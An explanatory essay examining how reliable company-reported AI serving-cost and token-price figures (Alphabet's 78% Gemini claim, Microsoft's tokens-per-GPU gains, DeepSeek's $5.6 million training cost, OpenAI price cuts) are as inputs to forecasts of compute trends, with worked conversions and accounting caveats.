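# How far company-reported hardware and AI-price figures can be trusted in forecasts of computing trends

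## The quantities a compute forecast needs

A compute forecast estimates how much computation AI developers and users will be able to buy in a future year, and at what price. Economists want such estimates to judge when AI will cost less than human labour, and policy researchers want them to judge how soon a capability that only a few people can afford today will become affordable to many. Much of the data has to come from the companies that design the chips and run the models, since outsiders rarely see the costs of either. The companies release it in fragments, such as a percentage on an earnings call, a new price list, or a chart comparing this year's chip with last year's.

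On 4 February 2026, Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company Alphabet, told investors that the company had lowered the "serving unit costs" of Gemini, Google's family of AI models, by 78% over 2025. He credited "model optimizations, efficiency and utilization improvements" (Alphabet, *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*, 2026). Nobody on the call defined the unit, and no analyst asked about it.

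A forecaster can conclude from this that something about serving Gemini got much cheaper for Google, but it is hard to conclude more without knowing what. Tunguz (2026), an investor who writes about technology companies, took the 78% to mean "a 4.5x improvement in tokens per GPU hour". A 78% fall does make something about 4.5 times cheaper, but Pichai mentioned neither tokens nor chip-hours in that sentence. A provider's costs can also fall because it pays less for each chip-hour, even if the chip does no more work in that hour.

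### Price, unit cost and markup

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often only part of a word, and providers bill by the token. Training produces a model, and running the trained model to answer requests is called inference, or serving. The research group Epoch AI explains in the documentation for its economic model, *GATE* (2025), that a developer pays for training once and can then copy the model freely, but pays for serving every time the model is used. Alphabet's 78% figure is about serving, so it is not evidence of what the next Gemini will cost to train.

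Unit cost is what the provider spends to serve one unit, which may be a token, a query or a whole response. If the cost per token halves while the typical answer doubles in length, the cost per answer stays the same. Alphabet changes units from one earnings call to the next. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) said that the cost of a response in AI Mode, Google's conversational search, had reached its lowest level since launch. He gave no number, and an outsider cannot combine that remark with the 78% figure to form a series.

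Price is what the customer faces, and it comes in two versions. The list price is the one a company posts publicly, per million tokens or per chip. The transaction price is what a buyer actually pays after discounts, negotiated terms and caching (a lower charge for text that the provider has already processed). Markup is the ratio of price to unit cost. It drops below one when the seller subsidises the buyer. So, by definition:

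price = unit cost × markup

Forecasters still forget the simple identity that price equals unit cost times markup. A provider that halves its price may have halved its unit cost and kept its markup the same. It may instead have kept its unit cost the same and cut its markup from 2 to 1, giving up its whole margin to win customers. Or it may have cut its unit cost by 78%, as Alphabet did, and raised its markup from 1 to about 2.3. The price falls by about half in all three cases, but only the first and third involve technical progress, and the third involves much more of it.

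Providers do not usually publish markups, so researchers have to work without them. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) used open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Because rival hosts can sell the same model, its price should be close to the cost of the hardware time, and a fall in price should mostly reflect a fall in cost. Across all models at the best-value end of the market, they found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. For open-weight models alone, after they adjusted for falling hardware prices, the factor was about 3 a year. Their method assumes that competition has squeezed the hosts' margins, which is plausible, though they could not observe those margins directly.

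### Effective compute

The second identity runs from dollars to capability:

effective compute = spending × hardware price-performance × algorithmic efficiency

Hardware price-performance is the number of operations per second that a dollar of hardware buys. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) measures this for GPUs, the chips that do most AI work, and adjusts for inflation. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability each operation yields. It rises when someone finds a way to get the same result with fewer operations.

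Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, relate investment to model performance in two steps. Hardware price-performance determines how many operations an investment buys, and algorithmic efficiency determines the performance a model reaches with those operations. They express both steps as general functions. *GATE* uses multipliers instead, H for hardware and S for software, so a unit of effective compute costs 1/(H × S) dollars.

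Some numbers help. *GATE* takes as its benchmark Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, at about $30,000 for 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. That comes to roughly 10<sup>18</sup> operations a year for each dollar, so a billion dollars of chips buys about 10<sup>27</sup> operations a year if they never rest and always run at full speed. Now let researchers double algorithmic efficiency. The chips still do 10<sup>27</sup> operations, but these are worth 2 × 10<sup>27</sup> of the old kind, and that second number is the effective compute. (A real data centre costs more than this, because cooling, power delivery and networking come on top of the chips.)

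Forecasters have combined the terms this way since at least 2020, when Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* plotted spending, hardware gains and algorithmic gains on a single graph of the compute available to the largest experiments. Epoch AI concedes that this simplification reduces all algorithmic progress to one dimension and ignores that an improvement may help more at one scale of computation than at another. The terms also affect different chips, since better software raises the value of every chip a company already has, whereas better hardware helps only with chips it has yet to buy.

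A forecast can depend heavily on the last term, the rate of efficiency progress. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) modelled whether AI systems that do AI research could set off self-sustaining acceleration with no additional chips or people. This happened in 49% of the simulations overall, in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli also notes that published estimates of the rate differ by an order of magnitude. A company figure that established the rate reliably would be very useful, which is a reason to be strict about which figures can do so.

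### Which claim bears on which term

Spending is the easiest quantity to use because everyone agrees on the unit. Alphabet reported $91.4 billion of capital expenditure for 2025. Most of it went into technical infrastructure, and about 60% of that went into servers, so server spending was at most about $55 billion. Not all of those servers run AI, but a forecaster can use the figure and know roughly how wrong it might be. The figure also needs regular updating, because IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026) put Alphabet's capital expenditure at $51.4 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone.

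Claims about chips can help estimate hardware price-performance if the forecaster also knows what buyers paid, but they are easy to misuse. In July 2026, Pichai said that Google's Axion processor offers 30% better performance per dollar than "peer offerings". That figure compares Google with its rivals on one date, so it doesn't measure the year-to-year change that a forecast needs.

Independent estimates of this term also have weaknesses. Epoch AI finds that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. It uses the theoretical maximum performance on the specification sheet, and its prices are mostly estimates of what buyers were paying, since most of these chips have no single list price. Markup also affects the estimates. Epoch AI prices Nvidia's chips at what customers pay, which includes Nvidia's margin, but prices Google's at roughly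 what Google pays its manufacturing partners. With these prices, Google's TPU v6e delivers almost six times the performance per dollar of an H100. Part of the gap is engineering and part is Nvidia's profit, and Epoch AI warns that the convention favors Google's chips.

For algorithmic efficiency, company evidence is thin and often amounts to an executive's opinion. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes a guess by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, that efficiency improves by a factor of about 4 a year. The post compares this with a factor of 3 a year from Gundlach and colleagues and an Epoch AI estimate that the compute needed to train a model to a given standard halves every 8 months, which is a factor of about 2.8 a year. The closeness of these figures is less reassuring than it looks, because Epoch AI measured training and Gundlach and colleagues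 measured the price of inference, and the two need not improve together.

A unit-cost claim like the 78% belongs in the first identity, as the change in unit cost. It doesn't fit cleanly into the second, because serving gets cheaper when chips improve, when algorithms improve, and when the provider leaves fewer chips idle. That last factor, utilization, has no term of its own in the formula. A forecaster who enters 4.5 as algorithmic efficiency and then multiplies by Epoch AI's 1.49 for hardware gets an improvement of 6.7 times a year, and has quite possibly counted the gain from new chips twice.

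The remaining figure, the price per token, is the easiest for forecasters to find, but it gives none of the three terms directly. The price differs from the cost by a markup, and even a forecaster who knew the markup exactly would learn only the cost of a token, not how much computation it took. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) records posted prices for input text from $0.01 to $150 per million tokens, a 15,000-fold range. Margins alone can hardly account for that range, since a very large model needs far more computation per token than a tiny one. The number of tokens per task also varies. Gundlach and colleagues point out that reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, can have a lower price per token and still cost more to use.

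### Converting between percentages, factors and log rates

Companies prefer to report percentages, which are awkward to calculate with. A fall of 78% leaves 22% of the old cost, so the cost has fallen by a factor of 1/0.22, or about 4.5. If the fall took a year, this is the annual factor, and its natural logarithm, about 1.51, is the log rate.

| Fall over one year | Share of old cost left | Annual factor | Log rate |
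|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.60 | 1.7 | 0.51 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.69 |
| 78% | 0.22 | 4.5 | 1.51 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 10 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 100 | 4.61 |

Log rates are useful because they add. If a cost falls 78% one year and 40% the next, the percentages sum to a meaningless 118%, but the log rates sum to 2.02, which is a factor of about 7.6, or a total fall of 87%. Log changes also add across the terms of an identity. Since price is unit cost times markup, the log change in price is the log change in unit cost plus the log change in markup.

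A percentage rise in performance per dollar corresponds to a smaller percentage fall in the cost of each operation. Chips that deliver 49% more operations per dollar make each operation 33% cheaper, since 1/1.49 is 0.67.

Falls over periods other than a year need to be annualised before they are compared. The annual factor is the factor for the whole period raised to the power of 12 divided by the number of months. A 90% fall in 18 months is a factor of 10, and 10 to the power of 12/18 is about 4.6 a year. Dividing 90% by 1.5 wrongly gives 60% a year, a factor of only 2.5. A 90% fall in 18 months is therefore almost exactly the same pace as a 78% fall in a year, though it sounds more impressive. Longer periods can make the pace look even faster than it is. Pilz and colleagues cite an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. That fall of more than 99% works out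 at about 3.8 times a year, slower than Alphabet's 78%.

### Carrying a rate forward

Trend extrapolation assumes that the past average yearly rate of change will continue. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, write the cost t years ahead as p<sub>t</sub> = p<sub>0</sub>e<sup>μt</sup>, where p<sub>0</sub> is today's cost and μ is the yearly log rate of change, negative when costs are falling. They tested a version of this rule on 53 technologies, forecasting from each past date with only the data available then, and worked out how the errors grow. The error in the logarithm of the forecast is the error in the yearly rate multiplied by the number of years ahead, plus the random shocks that accumulate over those years.

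A doubtful company figure distorts the first part, and the error compounds over the length of the forecast. Suppose prices actually fell by a little under 76% a year and the forecaster used 78%. The error in the natural log of the rate is 0.1 a year, which grows to 1.0 over ten years and puts the forecast off by a factor of 2.7. Even careful measurement leaves wide uncertainty. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for growth in chip price-performance runs from 36% to 66% a year, which compounds over five years to a gain of between 4.7-fold and 12.6-fold.

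Farmer and Lafond's formula for the expected size of the error also needs more than three past yearly changes, and an earnings call gives only one. Gemini's change in 2025, a log rate of 1.51, would be extraordinary as a lasting trend. DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in their data, averaged 0.84 a year, and transistors averaged 0.50. Farmer and Lafond also found that the technologies that improved fastest were the most erratic from year to year, so a forecaster has good reason to expect the next Gemini figure to be rather different.

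They also raise a difficulty they call ubiquitous, which is finding units that stay the same over time. A kilowatt-hour of electricity does, but television sets become much better from one decade to the next, so a series of their prices mixes different products. Alphabet's unit is harder to handle than a television because buyers have a less clear idea of what it is.

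## How companies calculate the cost cuts they report

A company's unit cost is an average over some period:

unit cost = cost assigned to serving ÷ units served

A reported fall compares two of these averages, one early and one late. The company decides which costs to include, what to count as a unit, which models to cover, and which start and end dates to use. Accounting rules don't settle these choices, because companies do not report serving cost per unit in their audited accounts, so two honest people with the same records could calculate quite different falls.

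### What counts as cost

Chips are usually the largest cost. A company spreads their price over the years it expects to use them and records each year's share as depreciation. It also counts power, cooling, buildings and network equipment. It may or may not include other costs, such as chips that sit idle waiting for requests, the engineers who keep the service running, and the research that produced the model.

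Suppose serving a million tokens costs a provider $0.80 in machines and $0.40 in staff and research. A year later, the machine cost has fallen to $0.20 and the other costs are unchanged. The provider can truthfully report either a 75% fall in machine costs or a 50% fall in full costs (from $1.20 to $0.60). The machine-cost figure is better for a compute forecast, but judging whether the provider can afford its current prices requires the full-cost figure.

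Serving costs are also hard to separate from research costs when both use the same machines. On Alphabet's February 2026 call, the company's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, named depreciation as a cause of higher spending under both cost of revenue and research and development. *DeepSeek-V3/R1 Inference System Overview* (2025) describes how the Chinese developer DeepSeek moves chips from serving to research at night, when fewer people use its models. A company that does this has to decide which department to charge for the chips during those hours, and charging research makes serving look cheaper.

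The same document shows how much the cost per token depends on which tokens are counted. Over one day in February 2025, DeepSeek used an average of 1,814 chips for serving, which it valued at $2 an hour each, or $87,072 for the day. Its models read 608 billion tokens and wrote 168 billion. Of the tokens they read, 342 billion were text the system had already processed and stored. Dividing the day's cost by all the tokens gives $0.11 per million. Leaving out the stored tokens gives $0.20, and counting only the tokens the models wrote gives $0.52. If users start pasting in longer documents, the first figure can fall even if answers cost just as much to write.

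### Alphabet's statements, 2024 to 2026

In April 2024, Google was testing AI-written answers, called SGE, at the top of its search results. In *Q1 earnings call*, Pichai (2024) said that "machine costs associated with SGE responses" had fallen 80% since the test began about a year earlier. The word "machine" suggests that he left out staff and research costs, but it is unclear whether he included power and buildings.

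In the same remarks he said that Google had developed AI models and algorithms more than a hundred times as efficient as those of 18 months before. That is a factor of about 22 a year, whereas an 80% fall in cost over a year is a factor of 5. Both claims could be true, since Google's best new algorithm may have little effect on the average cost of a live service. But a forecaster who used the efficiency figure instead of the cost figure would get an annual rate more than four times as high.

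By October 2024 the test had become a regular feature called AI Overviews. In Alphabet's *2024 Q3 Earnings Call* (2024), Pichai told investors that machine costs per query had fallen by more than 90% in eighteen months, "while doubling the size of our custom Gemini model". The SGE test began roughly eighteen months before October 2024, so this figure and the April one start from about the same point. If 20% of the original cost was left in April and 10% in October, the cost halved in those six months. That is equivalent to a fourfold fall per year, a little slower than in the first year.

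This inference is shaky. "More than 90%" could mean 91% or 94%, which would make the six-month factor 2.2 or 3.3. The first figure was also per response and the second per query. The users had changed too, from people who signed up for an experiment to the general public, and Google was extending AI Overviews that week to over a hundred more countries, to reach more than a billion people a month. The public probably repeats the same questions more often than early volunteers do, and a search engine can reuse an answer it has already written at almost no cost. If Google does this often, some of the fall in cost came from having more users.

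The remark about doubling the model's size helps investors judge what they were getting for the lower cost. If a model twice the size needs twice the computation, Google cut the cost of each operation by a factor of 20, not 10. But many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so doubling the size may not double the computation.

The 78% figure from February 2026 covers more than search, but it is unclear how much more. On that call, Alphabet reported over 750 million monthly users of the Gemini app, more than 8 million paid seats of its business version, and over 10 billion tokens a minute for customers who connect their own software to its models. Gemini also writes the answers in search. "Gemini serving unit costs" could be an average over all of these uses or only some of them. The phrase "over 2025" is also ambiguous, since it could compare December 2025 with December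 2024 or the fourth quarters of those years.

Pichai's 78% figure probably includes the cost of idle chips, because he credited "utilization improvements." Reducing the number of idle chips would not have changed the figure if he had counted only the chip time that requests use. This isn't certain, because engineers also use "utilization" to mean how much of a busy chip's arithmetic capacity a program uses. His 2024 figures may have left out idle chips, since he credited only hardware, engineering and technical breakthroughs that year.

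Three months later, Pichai (2026) changed the unit again, saying in the *Q1 2026 earnings call* that the cost of "core AI responses" had dropped by more than 30% since Google upgraded AI Overviews and AI Mode to Gemini 3. He did not explain which responses are core. The figure presumably excludes some responses, perhaps those from newer features he mentioned in the same remarks, such as restaurant booking.

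The starting date is also uncertain. Pichai said on 4 February that AI Overviews had moved to Gemini 3 "last week", so its period was three months by the time of Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) on 29 April. AI Mode had switched earlier, so its period was longer. A 30% fall is equivalent to a 4.2-fold fall per year if it took three months, and 2.4-fold if it took five.

A baseline set at an upgrade can also mislead because the upgrade itself may have raised the cost. Suppose a response cost 1.00 on the old model and 1.50 on the new one. A 30% cut would bring the cost down to 1.05, so the company could announce a large saving while still paying more per response than before the upgrade. Pichai's remarks don't show whether this happened.

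In July 2026, Pichai said that the cost of an AI Mode response had reached a record low, but he gave no number, so the fall could have been 50% or 1%. In the same remarks, he said that Google had recently combined AI Overviews and AI Mode into one search experience. If short questions that used to end with an AI Overview now count as AI Mode responses, the average cost of an AI Mode response falls without any engineering improvement.

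The Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*, a summary of the October 2026 call, has no serving-cost figure, but Pichai may still have given one, since press summaries leave out a great deal. The units he used earlier are also becoming harder to tell apart. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) quotes him saying that Google is building "one seamless experience" out of AI Overviews, AI Mode and traditional search.

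### Why the figures do not form a series

| Call | Unit | Measured from | Fall | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | SGE response | start of the test, about a year earlier | 80% | 5.0 |
| October 2024 | AI Overviews query | start of the test, 18 months earlier | more than 90% | more than 4.6 |
| February 2026 | Gemini serving, unit not stated | start of 2025 | 78% | 4.5 |
| April 2026 | "core AI response" | upgrade to Gemini 3, perhaps three to five months earlier | more than 30% | more than 2.4 to 4.2 |
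| July 2026 | AI Mode response | launch of AI Mode | no number | none |

The top two rows are largely the same evidence, so they give little independent support for the steady trend of between 4 and 5 times a year that the last column appears to show. The April 2024 figure covers the first year of the same 18 months as the October figure, and in log terms it accounts for about 70% of the October fall. The fourth row fits the trend only if its period is measured from late January.

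Multiplying all four factors together gives a fall in Google's costs of about 325-fold, but this counts the April 2024 reduction twice, because the October figure already includes it. Without the April figure, the result is 65-fold. That is still not a measured fall in cost. It leaves out the last two months of 2024, and it may count the end of 2025 twice, because AI Mode was already using Gemini 3 by then. It also combines the cost of a search query with the cost of an unspecified unit of Gemini. Changes over successive periods can be multiplied only if the thing measured at the end of one period is the same as the thing measured at the start of the next.

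Four of the five statements also measure the cut from a launch or an upgrade. A new service tends to be least efficient at launch, when engineers haven't yet tuned it and the company has set aside capacity for demand that may not come. Costs can fall quickly from there, but a company can't repeat the easy savings on the same product. A forecaster wants the pace of improvement for AI services in general, including those that have been running for years. Only the 78% figure covers a calendar year, and it is the only one without a stated unit.

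The statements do support the more modest conclusion that the machine cost of an AI answer in Google search fell roughly tenfold between spring 2023 and autumn 2024, even though the model got bigger. Some of that reduction probably carried over to other services, but the figure covers only one product, measured from its launch.

### How an average falls when nothing gets cheaper

Suppose a provider runs two models, a large one that costs $10 per million tokens to serve and a small one that costs $1. At the start of the year each handles half the tokens, and by the end the small one handles 90%.

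| | Large model, $10 | Small model, $1 | Average cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 50% of tokens | 50% of tokens | $5.50 |
| December | 10% of tokens | 90% of tokens | $1.90 |

The average has fallen by 65%, a factor of 2.9, because of a mix shift, although neither model has become cheaper to run. If the provider had kept the January shares fixed and compared each model with itself, it would have found no change.

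The average can fall even if nobody switches from one model to the other. If the provider served 100 million tokens in January and 1,000 million in December, use of the large model doubled from 50 million tokens to 100 million, and the total bill rose from $550 to $1,900. The average fell only because the provider added a lot of light work, such as short summaries that nobody asked for a year earlier.

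If a shift of this size contributed to a reported fall of 78%, the rest of the fall would be a factor of only 1.6, or about 36%. Outsiders cannot tell whether Gemini's mix shifted this much in 2025, or even in which direction. Alphabet reported that Gemini 3 Pro, one of its larger models, had processed three times as many tokens a day since its launch as its predecessor, 2.5 Pro. If larger models took a growing share of the work, that shift would have pushed the average cost up, and the 78% would understate the engineering progress.

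A shift in usage toward the small model is sometimes real progress. If the small model can now do what only the large one could do in January, customers who switch get the same work done for a tenth of the cost. A forecaster would want to count that saving. Separating it from the effect of added light work requires knowing which tasks moved to the small model, and an average over all tokens doesn't show that.

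Utilisation has a similar effect. Suppose a chip costs $2 an hour whether it is busy or idle, and produces a million tokens in each busy hour. If it is busy 30% of the time, a million tokens cost $6.67. At 60% they cost half as much, $3.33, with the same chip and model. This is a real saving for the provider, but it has a hard limit. At 100% the cost would be $2, so a provider that starts at 30% can cut its cost by a factor of 3.3 at most, and by less in practice because it needs some spare chips for busy moments. A forecaster who extrapolates the fall in cost from a year in which utilisation rose from 30% to 60% is assuming that it will reach an impossible 120% the year after.

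Depreciation can change the reported cost even when nothing physical has changed, because it depends on how long the company expects its hardware to last. A server that costs $240,000 adds $60,000 a year to costs if the company expects it to last four years, and $40,000 if it expects six. If depreciation makes up 60% of the cost of serving, switching from four years to six lowers unit cost by 20%. Alphabet made this change for its servers at the start of 2023, before the SGE test began, so it can't explain any of the falls in the table. But a company that changes its assumption in the middle of a period will report a fall or rise in cost that is unrelated to computing.

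Once a server has passed its expected life, the company stops recording depreciation on it, so work that runs on it seems to cost little more than the electricity. New equipment raises reported costs. Alphabet's depreciation rose by 38% in 2025, to $21.1 billion, and Ashkenazi expected it to grow faster in 2026. Gemini's unit cost could still have fallen by 78% if the number of units grew much faster than total depreciation. Readers cannot confirm the fall from the accounts, though, because the $21.1 billion also covers the equipment behind ordinary search, YouTube and everything else the company runs.

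### How 78% became 4.5 times the tokens

Tunguz's restatement of the 78% as 4.5 times the tokens per GPU-hour is easy to take apart with these examples in hand. If the unit was a response, then:

cost per response = cost of a chip-hour × tokens per response ÷ tokens per chip-hour

The restatement is right only if the first two terms on the right stayed the same throughout 2025. If a chip-hour instead became 30% cheaper for Google and the typical response became a quarter shorter, chips would need to produce only 2.4 times as many tokens an hour for the cost per response to fall by 78%. If the mix of models also shifted toward smaller ones, it is possible that no single model ran much faster than before.

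The new version looks more exact than the original because it has a decimal and names a physical quantity that an engineer could measure. It is also easier to misuse. Tunguz compared the 4.5 with a 90% gain in tokens per GPU that Microsoft had reported, and inferred that Google was finding "massive efficiencies" in its chips and model design. Alphabet had reported no such figure, so the two companies could not be compared this way. The post also dropped "over 2025" from Pichai's sentence, so readers cannot tell what period to use to annualise the fall.

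Tunguz also mislabeled a unit in the same post. Ten billion tokens a minute is about 430 trillion a month, but he called this an "annualized run rate" while comparing it with a monthly figure from December 2024. The 52-fold growth he calculated is right for the two numbers he used, but a reader who took the label literally and divided by twelve would get growth of about fourfold.

### Microsoft's tokens per GPU

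Microsoft has sometimes been more specific than Alphabet. But on its April 2025 earnings call, chief executive Satya Nadella said only that the company's cost per token had more than halved. He gave no starting date and named no model, so the statement has most of the faults of Alphabet's 78% figure. If costs halved over a year, they fell by a factor of 2 a year, but if they halved over six months, the annual rate was a factor of 4.

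On the next call, in July 2025, Nadella said that software improvements alone were getting 90% more tokens out of the same GPU than a year earlier, for the GPT-4o family of models, which OpenAI developed and Microsoft serves to its customers. This is a much better statement than the earlier one because it specifies the chip, the period, the cause and the model family. With 90% more tokens per GPU, each token needs 47% less chip time, which lowers its cost. Because the figure excludes gains from new hardware, a forecaster can multiply the 1.9-fold software gain by Epoch AI's figure of 1.49 for chip price-performance without counting hardware gains twice. The combined gain is about 2.8 times a year.

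Nadella's figure for tokens per GPU covers the GPT-4o "family", which includes GPT-4o mini. Mini is far smaller and cheaper to run than GPT-4o, so a shift in use toward it could raise the family's tokens per GPU with no change in software. Nadella's phrase "software alone" suggests that Microsoft had allowed for this, but he didn't say how.

A company can also raise tokens per GPU by having each GPU work on more requests at once, but each user then tends to wait longer for an answer. Unless the company also reports how fast answers arrive, an outsider can't tell whether the increase came from better software or from handling more requests at once.

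Microsoft's later figures covered different models. In October 2025 Nadella reported a gain of over 30% in tokens per GPU during the quarter for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. OpenAI had released GPT-5 only in August, so part of this gain came from tuning a new model. In January 2026 he reported a 50% gain in throughput for the OpenAI models behind Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, but gave no starting date. Multiplying 1.9 by 1.3 by 1.5 gives 3.7, but this product is as meaningless as Alphabet's 65 because each factor belongs to a different set of models. Microsoft also runs these models in very large volumes, where its engineers have the most to gain from tuning. Less popular models have probably improved more slowly.

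### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The best-known cost figure in AI concerns training, and the company that published it explained exactly how it got there. In *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek stated that training its V3 model took 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. It assumed a rental price of $2 an hour and multiplied:

2.788 million GPU-hours × $2 = $5.576 million

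Nearly all of this, 2.664 million hours, went into the main stage of training. Extending the length of text the model can handle took 119,000 hours, and the final tuning took 5,000.

DeepSeek measured the GPU-hours but assumed the price of $2 per GPU-hour. A reader who thinks $3 was a fairer price can recalculate the cost as $8.4 million. DeepSeek's GPU-hour figure is the best available evidence of how much computation went into this one training run. Readers can't adjust Alphabet's 78% figure in the same way, because Alphabet has published neither the cost nor the number of units.

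DeepSeek said plainly in its report that the training cost it gave covered only the official training run and left out earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data. Many people still read the figure as the cost of creating the model, or even of catching up with the American labs. A lab repeating the work from scratch would also have to pay for its own failed experiments.

Such a lab would also need the chips. DeepSeek used 2,048 of them for a total of 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days, and the rental price covers only that time. At about $30,000 each, the price Epoch AI uses for an H100, the chips alone would cost some $61 million to buy, eleven times the reported training cost. Neither figure is wrong, but the smaller one covers what the run used, while the larger is roughly what a lab must spend before starting if it can't rent a cluster.

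Newspapers compared the $5.6 million with the billions that American companies were spending on data centres, which sets one training run against years of investment. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Dario Amodei made a closer comparison, with the few tens of millions of dollars that Anthropic had spent training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He wrote that V3 came close to the performance of American models 7 to 10 months older. Amodei runs a competitor and had an interest in making DeepSeek look ordinary. But if efficiency improves fourfold a year, as he estimates, a model that cost $25 million to train would cost about $8 million to $11 million 7 to 10 months later, so the trend alone would explain more than half of the difference between $25 million and $5.6 million.

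## What posted token prices do and do not show

DeepSeek's cost figure is useful because readers can recalculate it, while a posted price can be checked directly against a customer's bill. If a company lists a model at $2 per million input tokens, a customer who sends it a million tokens pays $2 and would notice a charge of $3. Posted prices also have dates, and resellers repeat them. When OpenAI cut two of its prices on 30 July 2026, Amazon passed the same cuts on to its cloud customers that day, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces up to 80% lower prices for OpenAI GPT‑5.6 models* (2026).

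Old prices are easy to find too. OpenAI's *Pricing* still lists GPT-4 at $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, the same prices Microsoft announced when it began selling the model in spring 2023. Outsiders can therefore check an executive's claim about prices, which they cannot do for Alphabet's 78% figure.

A list price is still weak evidence of cost, because sellers change their markups for reasons that have nothing to do with computing.

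### Which way the markup pushes the trend

| What happens | Effect on prices | Error from reading price as cost |
|---|---|---|
| A seller stops subsidising and starts to profit | The price falls less than cost, or rises | Underestimates progress |
| A seller starts to subsidise, or joins a price war | The price falls more than cost | Overestimates progress |
| A launch premium wears off | The price falls while cost stays the same | Overestimates progress |
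| An introductory discount ends | The price rises while cost stays the same | Underestimates progress |
| Buyers make more use of discounts and caching | The list price stays put while buyers pay less | Misses a fall in the price paid |

The effect of subsidy can be large. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) put Anthropic's margin at -94% in 2024 and about +40% in 2025. If those margins mostly reflect serving costs, Anthropic spent $1.94 for each dollar of revenue in 2024 and $0.60 in 2025. At constant prices and with the same mix of products, that change would require a 69% fall in unit cost, which a forecaster looking only at the price list would miss.

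OpenAI's losses don't show that it sells tokens below cost. Axios gave a projection that the company would burn $14 billion in 2026, but OpenAI also pays for research and training, so it can lose billions while charging more for each token than the token costs to serve. *The Unsustainable Subsidy* (Tunguz, 2026) uses three years of list prices to argue that OpenAI seems to have subsidised its flagship for a while and then raised the price. List prices can't settle this, because a low price can reflect either a low markup or a low cost.

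Launch premiums are clearest for reasoning models. OpenAI's o1 cost $15 per million input tokens in late 2024. A few months later DeepSeek offered a rival, R1, at $0.55, and *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* concludes that the extra charge for reasoning reflected market power rather than cost. The price gap doesn't prove this, because R1 may have been cheaper to run or DeepSeek may have sold it at a loss. But OpenAI now sells o1's successor, o3, for $2, so part of o1's price was probably a premium for having no competitors.

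Competition can also leave several companies charging exactly the same prices. In his running log of model prices, *99 posts tagged “llm-pricing”*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) recorded that the smallest current models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all cost $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for shorter prompts. At the top of the range, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 both cost $8 and $40, and earlier versions of both cost $10 and $50. Different companies running different models are very unlikely to have identical costs, so they are probably matching each other's prices. If so, a cut by one company can bring down the others' prices even if their costs haven't changed.

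*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* dates the start of this kind of competition to May 2024, the month of the sharpest break in the price trend according to its statistical test. DeepSeek entered the market that month at $0.14, but OpenAI also released GPT-4o, at a sixth of GPT-4's input price, so the date alone isn't enough to separate the effect of competition from that of better technology.

Discounts and caching affect what buyers pay without changing the headline price. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens, but the same page lists input prices from $0.50, for cached text in a job that can wait, to $40, for new text in a very long prompt that needs a fast answer, an 80-fold range. Large customers may also negotiate private terms. In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving subscribers on plans of $100 to $500 a month an equal amount of credit to spend on tokens.

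The headline price can also understate a cut. GPT-6.2 Astra's input and output prices are 20% lower than GPT-6 Astra's, but its price for cached text is 60% lower. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) measured a coding agent's token use and found that, at low thinking effort, about 90% of tokens were cached input, 7% fresh input and under 4% output. For a customer with that mix, the average price per token fell by about 31%, ignoring the charge for storing text.

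### Taylor's 100-fold and Altman's 150-fold

In March 2026 Bret Taylor, chairman of OpenAI's board, told a telecoms conference in Barcelona that the cost of running a state-of-the-art AI model had fallen 100-fold in 18 months. According to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI Chairman Said AI Model Costs Fell 100-Fold in 18 Months* (2026), he said that GPT-4 cost $60 per million output tokens three years earlier and that GPT-4o now cost 60 cents.

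OpenAI lists GPT-4o at $10. The 60-cent model is the smaller GPT-4o mini, which the company launched at that price in July 2024 (OpenAI, *GPT‑4o mini*, 2024). The table compares each candidate with GPT-4, which came out in March 2023 at $30 for input and $60 for output.

| Model | Input price | Output price | Input fall | Output fall | Output fall, annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | $5.00 | $15.00 | 6-fold | 4-fold | 3.3 |
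| GPT-4o, August 2024 | $2.50 | $10.00 | 12-fold | 6-fold | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o mini, July 2024 | $0.15 | $0.60 | 200-fold | 100-fold | 32 |

Either Taylor or the reporter dropped the word "mini". With the model that the article names, the output price fell 6-fold, not 100-fold.

The dates are also a problem. GPT-4o mini came out 16 months after GPT-4, so "18 months" is about right for a fall that ended in July 2024, but the comparison between "three years ago" and "now" covers 36 months. A 100-fold fall over 18 months is a factor of 22 a year, compared with only 4.6 a year over 36 months. OpenAI still charges 60 cents per million tokens for GPT-4o mini's output, so the model's price hasn't fallen since its launch.

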